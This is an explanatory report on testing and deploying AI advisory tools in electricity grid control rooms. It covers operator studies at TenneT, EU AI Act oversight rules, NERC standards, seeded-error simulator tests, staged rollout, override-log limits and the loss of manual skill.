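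Viebahn and colleagues evaluated the tool in the control room with one operator at a time. In the first round, all eight users filled in a trust questionnaire and went through the 11 sub-tasks. Three of them later carried out a few broader tasks in their own way while the researchers recorded them, and then rated workload and usability. The researchers chose two of the three for their excellent first-round results, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the ratings, and the third for a weaker result, to see whether it made a difference.

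| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (low is good) | 0.0 | 3 |
| Match with the steps the designers expected | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

All eight operators completed every sub-task. Four needed no help, and two asked only about the drawings that show the switching actions in a substation. The other two needed help more often. The exact switching actions were therefore the hardest thing to find in an otherwise clear display.

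The usability score comes from the System Usability Scale, ten statements that people rate from 1 to 5. The published average and spread fit individual scores of 90, 92.5 and 92.5, so the operator with the weaker first round apparently found the tool about as usable as the other two. Among the positive statements, the one about how well the tool is integrated got the lowest ratings, 3 to 4 out of 5.

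A workload score of exactly zero means that all three operators gave the most favourable rating on every scale. They were planning for the next day, at their own pace, with a tool they knew. Viebahn and colleagues offer their results as a baseline for future versions, but no later version can improve on this score. It also can't show whether GridOptions makes the job easier, because the operators did not rate the same work without the tool.

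The trust score partly concerns AI tools in general. The operators had little experience with them, were neutral about relying on them and saw potential in them, but disagreed about how much transparency they needed. The gap between TenneT's 69 out of 100 and PNNL's 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5 does not show how much more trustworthy GridOptions is. Both adapted the same trust questionnaire, but the statements and the maturity of the tools differed.

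The study's most important limit, which Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, is that no task contained a poor solution from the AI. They also note that a high workload or a more stressful situation might have led to other results. The operators made so few mistakes that the study couldn't show how well they recover from one. The scores of 90 and above therefore show only that operators can use GridOptions when it is right and they have time.

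### The Joint Control Framework

The last two scores in the table come from the Joint Control Framework, which Lundberg and Johansson published in 2021. Researchers use it to diagram how people and machines share a task. They place each step on a timeline, mark it as a perception, a decision or an action, and assign it to one of six levels, from concrete equipment to the operator's view of the whole situation.

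| Level | Example from congestion management |
|---|---|
| Frames | Recognising that tomorrow's problem is congestion and not, say, low voltage |
| Goals | Deciding that the grid needs a remedy |
| Values | Weighing safety against efficiency |
| Generic | A plan for rearranging a substation that operators can adapt and reuse |
| Implementation | The exact sequence of steps, within voltage and current limits |
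| Physical | The state of a particular line or breaker |

For GridOptions, the researchers found a pattern of 20 steps, some of which only involve opening or selecting something in the tool:

| Stage | Steps | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1–4 | Decided to study the next day's congestion, opened the tool, and chose and loaded the data |
| Identifying the problem | 5–10 | Looked at the default plan, found the congested hours, opened a detailed table and saw which lines would be overloaded and by how much |
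| Solving the problem | 11–20 | Decided that a remedy was necessary, displayed the tool's other plans, picked the best, examined its flows in the same way and opened the substation drawing to see the switching actions |

Before the test, designers draw the pattern they expect, then compare it with the recordings. If operators keep jumping back from the detailed table to the overview, the overview may lack a figure they need. At TenneT, the recorded steps matched the expected ones completely. The consistency score, which is 100 minus the standard deviation between operators, was just under 100 because operators sometimes skipped the last two steps when they already knew the switching actions.

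All 20 steps in the drawing concern the tool and its own data. No step has an operator compare a plan with live measurements, run a separate study or ask whether a crew is at work. This may be reasonable for a plan that operators will review again before carrying it out. But if the tool's data were wrong, an operator who followed the expected pattern perfectly would miss the error and still score 100. Before a test with seeded errors, designers should therefore add to the expected pattern the checks they want operators to make. Skipping the substation drawing would also matter more in such a test, because a wrong switching action might be visible only there.

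### An overload that the forecast missed

A real event at TenneT shows how much checking operators do outside such a tool. For the master's thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) watched eight operators in a regional control room during two half-shifts and spoke with four of them. Koster could not film or record the screens, but several congestion problems occurred during the visit.

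In one of them, the load on a connection rose to 110%. This was probably the calculated load after a possible failure, which operators there temporarily allow to reach 100 to 120%. The senior operator looked for nearby equipment that could help and opened the forecast, which showed no congestion. At 120%, alarms confirmed that the problem was serious. The operator tested two ways of rerouting the power, but neither was good enough. Redispatch would have taken too long, and a forced shutdown was too risky.

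The operator then tested isolating a section of the grid. This would remove the overload but leave the section unable to withstand another failure. The operator accepted that risk for a short time, wrote down the switching sequence and passed it to a regional colleague to carry out. With the immediate problem under control, the operator arranged redispatch to remove a surplus of 50 megawatts. One producer could not reduce output enough, so the operator added a second. The operator found the cause only after this, when it emerged that a plant that had declared zero output was producing 70 megawatts.

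GridOptions takes its data from the same forecasting software, so its advice for that hour would also have left out the 70 megawatts, however good its search method was. Testers at TenneT could turn this event into a seeded error by giving operators a plan based on the plant's declared output while the live display shows its actual output. In the matching scenario, where the advice is correct, the plan would be the same but the plant would really be idle.

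Koster's other observations strengthen the case for such a test. Forecasts were updated only every one to three hours and gave no reasons for the congestion they predicted, so operators cross-checked them against weather, market prices and maintenance schedules. They did this mostly in quiet moments. During congestion, they sometimes watched only the bar charts of line loading. An operator who reliably catches bad data when it is quiet may therefore not look for it during an overload.

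### Designs for two-way teamwork

GridOptions passes information only to operators, who can choose among its plans but can't tell it to try a different idea. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) propose a version that would let operators do this in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*. They based it on two sessions in TenneT's control room, where operators explained their reasoning aloud, and used the Joint Control Framework to design a different form of teamwork for each time horizon.

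| Time horizon | Operator | AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | Restricts the search to one region and less than five minutes | Looks for remedies that would also withstand a further failure | One plan to carry out now |
| Later the same day | Fixes the layout of one substation and asks for the next improvement | Optimises the rest, then warns if new forecasts make the plan ineffective | Several plans that build on each other |
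| Next day | Picks two conflicting forecasts and has each remedy tested against the other forecast | Calculates remedies for both | A plan that works in either case, which the operator can still postpone |

The reasoning behind this is sound. Well before real time, operators have time but poor forecasts, so exploring options is useful but committing to one is premature. Close to real time, they know what the problem is but have little time to solve it. The real-time design is the hardest to justify by this reasoning. If a calculation takes nearly five minutes, an operator with a six-minute decision window has about one minute to read the result, check it and give the order. That design would work only with a faster search or a remedy that takes less time to carry out.

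Operators have not tested the design. Koster presented it in two one-hour online sessions, one with a TenneT researcher and one with the lead engineer of the optimisation tool. Operators could not take part because of staff shortages, and many of the planned functions did not exist yet. Both experts liked a timeline that shows how well a plan holds up as forecasts change. The researcher found the panel for managing calculations confusing.

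The lead engineer also raised the more basic objection that, once an operator has set the limits, the optimisation should ideally do a perfect job by itself, without step-by-step steering. Koster replies that operators know things the software does not and should remain involved as its judges. A test could help settle this. Operators would steer the search in one set of trials and only choose from finished plans in the other, with the same deadline and the same seeded errors. Testers would compare how many sound remedies operators order in time.

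Two-way teamwork also creates a new kind of error for such a test to examine. An operator in a hurry may restrict the AI's search to the wrong region and exclude the only good remedy. The AI can then return the best plan within those limits, and the operator may mistake it for the best plan overall.

### What Nordic operators expect

*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports on a questionnaire answered by 15 Nordic grid operators. They said that a more volatile power system requires them to do more active balancing. They regarded automation as essential but worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Earlier experience with too many tools and outdated systems had made them hesitant.

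Fifteen volunteers can't represent all Nordic operators, and their opinions don't show how they would use an AI tool at work. But their complaint about too many tools fits what researchers found by other methods. PNNL's participant had to translate bus numbers, TenneT's users gave integration their lowest usability ratings, and Koster saw operators switching between six personal displays and a shared wall of screens. A company that adds an AI tool without removing or connecting another one is likely to meet some resistance, even from operators who want more automation.

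### AI4REALNET's test protocol

The largest planned tests are part of AI4REALNET, a European project on power grids, railways and air traffic control that runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million. Its partners include TenneT and the French transmission company RTE. The TenneT evaluation and the design study were both part of the project.

AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* (deliverable D4.1) sets out 62 indicators and 12 scenarios. It describes two validation campaigns, which are to produce all of the project's results. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, the protocol should assess technical performance, robustness and safety, and the best balance between AI and people.

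According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the project up to September 2025, the human part includes trust, usability and collaboration. The researchers plan to use InteractiveAI, the open-source operator interface, to measure workload, trust and user experience. They also want to assess whether people and AI learn from each other, how much autonomy people keep and the long-term effects. These last subjects are welcome additions because a one-day test can't show whether operators lose skill over several years.

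The project has also published software that trains a personal model for each user to estimate mental performance and detect stress from body signals in real time. Grid testers should treat its output with the same caution as that of other such models until tests with operators under realistic conditions show that it is accurate.

There is still little evidence from operators. The September 2025 report describes methods and software but gives no results from tests with operators. The publications that CORDIS listed in May 2026 include the TenneT evaluation but no results from either campaign. In a presentation that LF Energy published in February 2026, the project said it would bring its components together on a computer at RTE that April and release more software in September 2026 and March 2027. Published descriptions of the protocol don't mention deliberately adding errors to the advice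 given to operators.

A test facility for congestion management could later provide a more realistic setting. Dognini describes plans to create artificial grid data for AI tests, run them on a real-time simulator and publish guidelines for using the artificial networks, including in studies of how control room operators work with AI. Shared test networks would also make it easier for companies to pool their results.

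### What the studies tested

The table includes two earlier studies in which grid staff had no AI tool, because both measured workload during real shifts. Grid companies may have run other tests without publishing them.

| Study | People | Override of wrong advice | Explanations under time pressure | Escalation | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenskovitch and colleagues, PNNL | 1 research engineer | No seeded errors, though the participant ignored some poor advice | No | No, one person played every role | Yes, with ratings and heart signals |
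| Viebahn and colleagues, TenneT | 8 operators, 3 of them for workload | No | No | No | Yes, with ratings, but only in calm conditions |
| Koster, TenneT | 8 operators observed | No | No | Observed between colleagues, not tested | No |
| Koster and colleagues, TenneT and Delft | Operators in 2 sessions | No | No | No | No |
| Svensson and colleagues, Nordic survey | 15 operators | No | No | No | Only opinions about stress |
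| AI4REALNET campaigns | No operator results listed by May 2026 | Not mentioned in published descriptions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Planned |
| Afzal and colleagues, Australia | 3 operators, no AI tool | No | No | No | Yes, with ratings and heart signals |
| Sturman and colleagues, Australia | 38 controllers of local networks, no AI tool | No | No | No | Yes, with ratings, eye tracking and blood oxygen in the brain |

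## Deciding whether a tool may be used in live operation

Published studies don't show how often grid operators catch wrong advice, so a company has to base its decision on tests with its own operators. European rules list what the people who oversee an AI system must be able to do, and North American rules make grid companies and their certified operators responsible for reliability, but neither sets a pass mark for these tests.

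### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stands after an amendment in July 2026. The provider, usually the developer, has to supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can do five things. In the example with old data about line 6, testers could check them like this:

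| Ability | Test | Result that would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Operators estimate its accuracy in routine congestion and in storms. Later, the tool freezes during a scenario. | Estimates for storms are far too high, or nobody notices the frozen display. |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Operators solve matched scenarios with wrong advice and without the tool. | They do worse with wrong advice than with none. |
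| (c) Interpret the output correctly | After reading the advice for 20 seconds, operators say what would change it. | They think the tool would still open line 5 if it knew that line 6 was out. |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The tool recommends opening line 5, and operators have six minutes. | No sound alternative is under way in time. |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | An AI agent opens line 5 as the first of two steps, and the operator stops it there. | The agent halts but leaves line 4 overloaded. |

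Item (b) requires only awareness, which is not enough to protect the grid. In Skitka's study, students who were taught about commission errors made fewer of them but just as many omission errors. The test in the table therefore measures what operators do. For item (e), the grid must be in a safe state, not just the software.

The Act requires the provider to enable people to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that a reject button, a manual and a training course are sufficient. A checklist can confirm only that these exist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, with tests of whether oversight works, which take more resources and depend on the context.

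Article 14 also lets the provider leave some measures to the company that uses the system. These probably include staffing and training on a particular grid, which the provider can't test for the company. The Act requires two people to verify a result only for certain biometric identification systems, so it doesn't require a control room to have a second operator check AI advice.

### Is a grid tool high-risk?

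Article 14 applies only if the tool is high-risk. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which tools are high-risk, and *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, sets out the conditions for infrastructure. The developer must intend the tool as a safety component for managing or operating infrastructure such as the electricity supply, and the company using it must be officially designated a "critical entity". A safety component directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, so tools that only inform, support or optimise don't count.

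An AI agent that disconnects overloaded lines would probably meet this definition. Advisory tools are much harder to classify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a list of examples, treats a tool that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, but not if it detects anomalies for an operator to check. A developer would probably struggle to tell the two apart, since an operator who checks an anomaly is usually deciding something about grid stability.

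The list also excludes a tool that warns the control room of an impending outage, partly on the grounds that a false warning doesn't cause an outage. That reasoning doesn't account for missed warnings. If operators have come to rely on the tool and it misses a problem, they may lose the time they needed to prevent the outage, as happened in Ohio in 2003 when ordinary alarm software failed.

None of the electricity examples is a tool that recommends switching or redispatch. A developer could describe GridOptions as optimisation, while a regulator could reply that it exists to prevent overloads. Leaving the decision to a person does not rule out high-risk status under the draft, as Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) points out. The final guidelines may be clearer. But they will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively,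 according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the obligations for infrastructure systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use by then stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030.

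Under the draft, a company can demand high-risk compliance in its procurement documents without revealing whether it is a critical entity, so it doesn't have to wait for lawyers to settle the tool's legal category. Whatever the category, the company needs to know whether its operators can override the tool, so the classification should affect the paperwork more than the tests.

### Binding standards and advice in North America

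NERC's binding standards give companies and operators duties that apply whatever software they use. Transmission operators, for example, must keep their area reliable, and NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards and Definitions* contains the equivalent duty for reliability coordinators. Neither text has an exception for a company that followed bad advice from a tool.

NERC's *PER-003-2* allows a person without a certificate to carry out reliability tasks at a real-time operating position only under the direct supervision of a certified operator, who has "ultimate responsibility" for those tasks. The rule covers only people, but an AI agent that can open a breaker should probably be supervised at least as closely as a trainee.

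NERC's *Reliability Standard PER-005-2* requires a systematic training programme. The earlier version, which FERC approved in 2010, already required companies to verify that each operator could perform their tasks and to provide emergency training. Companies could add seeded errors to these exercises at little extra cost. The results would probably stay private, because companies keep the training records for inspection and don't submit them to FERC.

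NERC's 2024 white paper on AI recommends that the operator have the final input. Companies are not required to follow this recommendation, because white papers are not standards. Having the final input also doesn't require reviewing the tool's advice, so an operator who accepts every suggestion within two seconds would still meet the recommendation.

Later federal action has mainly treated AI as a consumer of electricity. Patel (2026) reports in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* that FERC told NERC in July to file mandatory standards for data centres and other large computing loads. NERC and PJM followed with proposals in November, according to Patel's (2026) *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. No NERC standard or federal order appears to deal specifically with AI advice in control rooms.

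The most relevant official text is *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC), voluntary guidance from nine security agencies in seven countries that NSA (2025) announced in December. Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment. The agencies recommend testing AI away from production systems first, logging its inputs and outputs, and setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. They don't specify the thresholds, so each company has to choose its own. They also say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in such settings.

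### How the nuclear industry validates a control room

Nuclear regulators have long had to judge whether a crew and a new control room work well enough together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guideline for such reviews, NUREG-0711, calls the final test integrated system validation. Testers choose scenarios that represent normal operation, equipment failures and accidents. Crews of the normal size run these scenarios in a full simulator, and people independent of the designers should judge how the crews perform.

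The testers set the pass criteria before the first run. They separate pass-or-fail measures, such as whether the plant stayed within its limits, from diagnostic measures that help explain the result. They trace every failure to a cause, such as a display, a procedure or the training. The designers correct the cause, and the testers check that the correction works.

Grid companies could adopt most of this at almost no cost, including writing down the criteria beforehand, having someone outside the project judge the results, and keeping a list of failures and their causes. The main expense is crew time. If five crews of three people each spend three days in the simulator, one validation takes 45 operator-days. Repeating it for a tool that changes every month would take 540 operator-days a year, more than two full-time operators work in a year, in a control room that has only 15.

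A nuclear control room rarely changes once the plant is running, but a vendor may update an AI tool often. So it makes more sense to run the full validation before the first live use and after major changes, and a shorter test after other updates. Grid companies also have to revise their test scenarios more often than nuclear plants do, because new lines and power plants change which failures matter.

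### Combining results without hiding a failure

Managers often want one overall score. In this invented example, eight operators tested a tool, and the company had fixed the criteria beforehand.

| Measure | Criterion | Result | As a score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | At least 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Workload no higher than in the busiest work the company already accepts | 8 of 8 operators | 8 of 8 | 100 |
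| Sound action in time when the advice was right | At least 22 of 24 trials | 23 of 24 | 96 |
| Sound action in time when the advice relied on old data | 8 of 8 operators | 8 of 8 | 100 |
| Sound action in time when the tool missed an overload | 8 of 8 operators | 3 of 8 | 38 |

The average is 83. If the company had set the pass mark at 75, the tool would have passed even if all eight operators had missed the overload. An average also allows absurd trade-offs. One more operator missing the overload would lower the last score by 12.5 points, and the developers could make up for this by improving usability from 80 to 92.5.

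The company should instead require the tool to meet every criterion:

pass = usability met AND workload met AND each type of error caught

This tool fails. To find out why, the testers compare the results with those from the same situation without the tool, in which seven of the eight operators found the overload. With the tool, five missed it, so the tool made operators worse at noticing it. According to the log, four of those five never opened the contingency analysis display, and the other opened it too late. The favourable workload ratings are consistent with operators checking less. Showing the contingency analysis results beside the tool's own list might fix the problem.

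Strict criteria can also reject a good tool. If operators catch 95% of each type of error and their results are independent, the chance that all eight operators catch a given type is 0.95^8, or 66%. With three types of error, the chance that they all catch all three falls to 29%. A single miss should therefore lead to an investigation and a new test rather than automatically end the project.

A company that repeats the test until the tool passes will eventually approve a bad one. If operators catch only 70% of errors, all eight operators will catch the error in about 6% of attempts, and there is about a 45% chance that this happens at least once in ten attempts. Testers should repeat a test only after correcting something, and they should use a new scenario each time and report every attempt. Even after a perfect result, the true miss rate could still be as high as 31%, so the company also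 needs to introduce the tool into live use gradually.

### From the simulator to full use

An American standard from 2021, ANSI/HFES 400, defines nine human readiness levels, which rate how well a design suits its users as it moves towards live use. They complement the more familiar levels of technical readiness. At level 6, users have shown in a realistic simulator or the real setting that the design works. At level 9, people are using it successfully in operation, with continued monitoring. A tool that has processed live data for a year without crashing may be technically mature, but if no operator has faced one of its errors, nobody knows whether people are ready to use it.

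For a grid tool, four stages are practical:

| Stage | Who sees the advice | What the company logs | What sends the tool back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Operators who are off shift | Seeded errors caught, time margins, checks, ratings | Any criterion not met |
| Shadow running | Engineers, but not the operators on shift | Advice, age of the data, tool version, the operators' own actions and the flows that followed | Advice that would have broken a limit, or old data without a warning |
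| Advice in limited hours | Operators on shift, with an extra colleague present | The same, plus displays opened, overrides and reasons | An operator carries out harmful advice, or checks become much rarer |
| Full use | All operators | The same, plus results of audits and of exercises without the tool | Too many errors, an untested update, or slower manual work |

**Shadow running** means running the tool on live data while its output has no effect on operations. Operators on shift must not see the advice, because it could influence them even if they tried to ignore it. This stage shows how accurate the tool is with real measurements, late data and unusual maintenance work. It can't show whether operators would have caught the tool's errors, but engineers can save those errors and use them in the simulator.

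Shadow running takes a long time to cover rare situations. If the tool gives one recommendation a day and 5% of them come during storms, it will give about 18 storm recommendations a year. The company needs 59 storm recommendations without an error to show that fewer than 5% of them are wrong, and collecting that many would take more than three years. Replaying recorded storms is faster, but the test is valid only if the developers did not train the tool on those storms.

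**Limited hours** usually means weekdays, when support staff are in the building, so the tool may be tested only under easy conditions. The company should therefore extend its use one condition at a time, for example to nights and then to planned outages, and test it in the simulator again before allowing it in storms.

The limits for sending the tool back should be numerical. Suppose the tool gives 100 recommendations a month, engineers review all of them, and 2% were wrong during shadow running. The expected average is then two errors a month. If the company withdraws the tool whenever engineers find six or more errors in a month, chance alone will trigger a withdrawal in fewer than 2% of months. If the error rate triples, the chance of triggering a withdrawal is 55% each month, so the company will take almost two months on average to withdraw the tool. This rule can detect a gradual decline,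 but the company should stop using the tool the same day if a single recommendation would have caused a serious violation.

### What override logs can't show

Once the tool is in use, the log records what operators accepted and rejected, but not whether they were right. An operator who rejects a plan never sees its result. An operator who accepts one may see the overload disappear without learning that the plan exposed another line to the next failure. Two control rooms could have identical override logs and very different safety:

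| | Control room A | Control room B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rejected | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 45 | 50 |
| Right advice rejected | 15 | 10 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 5 | 150 |

A company that reviewed only the overrides would rate control room B slightly higher, because a larger share of its rejections was justified. The company also has to review accepted advice. A random sample of 100 accepted recommendations would typically contain about 16 errors in B and none or one in A. Engineers should also review every case with old data or several lines out of service, because a random sample contains few of these.

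The engineers should judge each recommendation before they learn what the operator did. They still have to simulate actions that nobody took, and if their grid model contains the same mistake as the tool's, they will approve the tool's wrong advice. Measurements taken after accepted actions provide at least a partial check on the model.

Asking operators for a reason for each override during an overload takes time and encourages them to pick the first reason on the list. It is better to ask in a short conversation at the end of the shift. If managers ask operators to justify overrides but never acceptances, operators will learn that agreeing with the tool is the safest choice for them.

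Airport scanners sometimes insert an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, record whether the screener reports it and then reveal that it was a test. This gives airports the ground truth that live work usually lacks. A grid company shouldn't insert false advice on a live shift, because an operator might act on it or miss a real problem while checking it. It should run these tests in the simulator instead, and can repeat them on regular training days.

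### Retesting after updates

An update to an AI tool can invalidate earlier test results without anyone in the control room noticing. NERC's standard CIP-010 requires companies to track changes to a recorded baseline configuration of their systems. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor can change how an AI tool behaves without changing that baseline. The company's change process may therefore never detect the change. The purchase contract should forbid unannounced updates and let the company keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

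Engineers can begin retesting without operators. They run the old and new versions on the same past cases and seeded errors, and examine every case where the advice differs. Operators need to take part again if the display or explanations have changed, or if the new version makes different kinds of mistakes. A large improvement in accuracy is also a reason to involve them again, because they may check the advice less when errors become rare.

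The tool can get worse even if no one updates it, because new data may no longer resemble the data it learned from. CISA and its partner agencies call this model drift. A new transmission line or large battery could cause it, so the company should rerun the archive with the new equipment included before that equipment goes into service.

### Practising without the tool

A tool that works well takes away practice that operators need for when it fails. Suppose eight operators share 50 overloads a year. Without the tool, each operator solves about six a year. If the tool handles nine out of ten, each operator solves fewer than one a year by hand.

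The joint guidance warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose manual skills, but it cites no measurements from control rooms. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If this carries over to the grid, operators will become slow at deciding which breaker to open well before they forget how to open it.

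Evidence also comes from medicine, where AI marks possible growths during bowel examinations. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences between patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. But it suggests that skill could decline within months, in which case an annual exercise would be too infrequent.

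Companies can let operators practise working without the tool in the simulator or by switching it off during some live shifts. Switching it off is safer on quiet shifts, but these offer only easy problems, so operators need the simulator to practise handling storms and several failures at once. The exercises should include diagnosis, because an operator who receives a complete description of an overload practises only the final steps.

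If the company picks live shifts without the tool at random from those with enough staff, it can also use them to measure the tool's effect. For example, if it switches the tool off in one shift out of 20, after a year it can compare overload times, redispatch costs and new violations with and without the tool under similar conditions. An override log can't provide this comparison. If the tool saves a lot of money, the company loses those savings in each shift without it, and can weigh that loss against the cost of a storm in which nobody on duty can solve an overload by hand.
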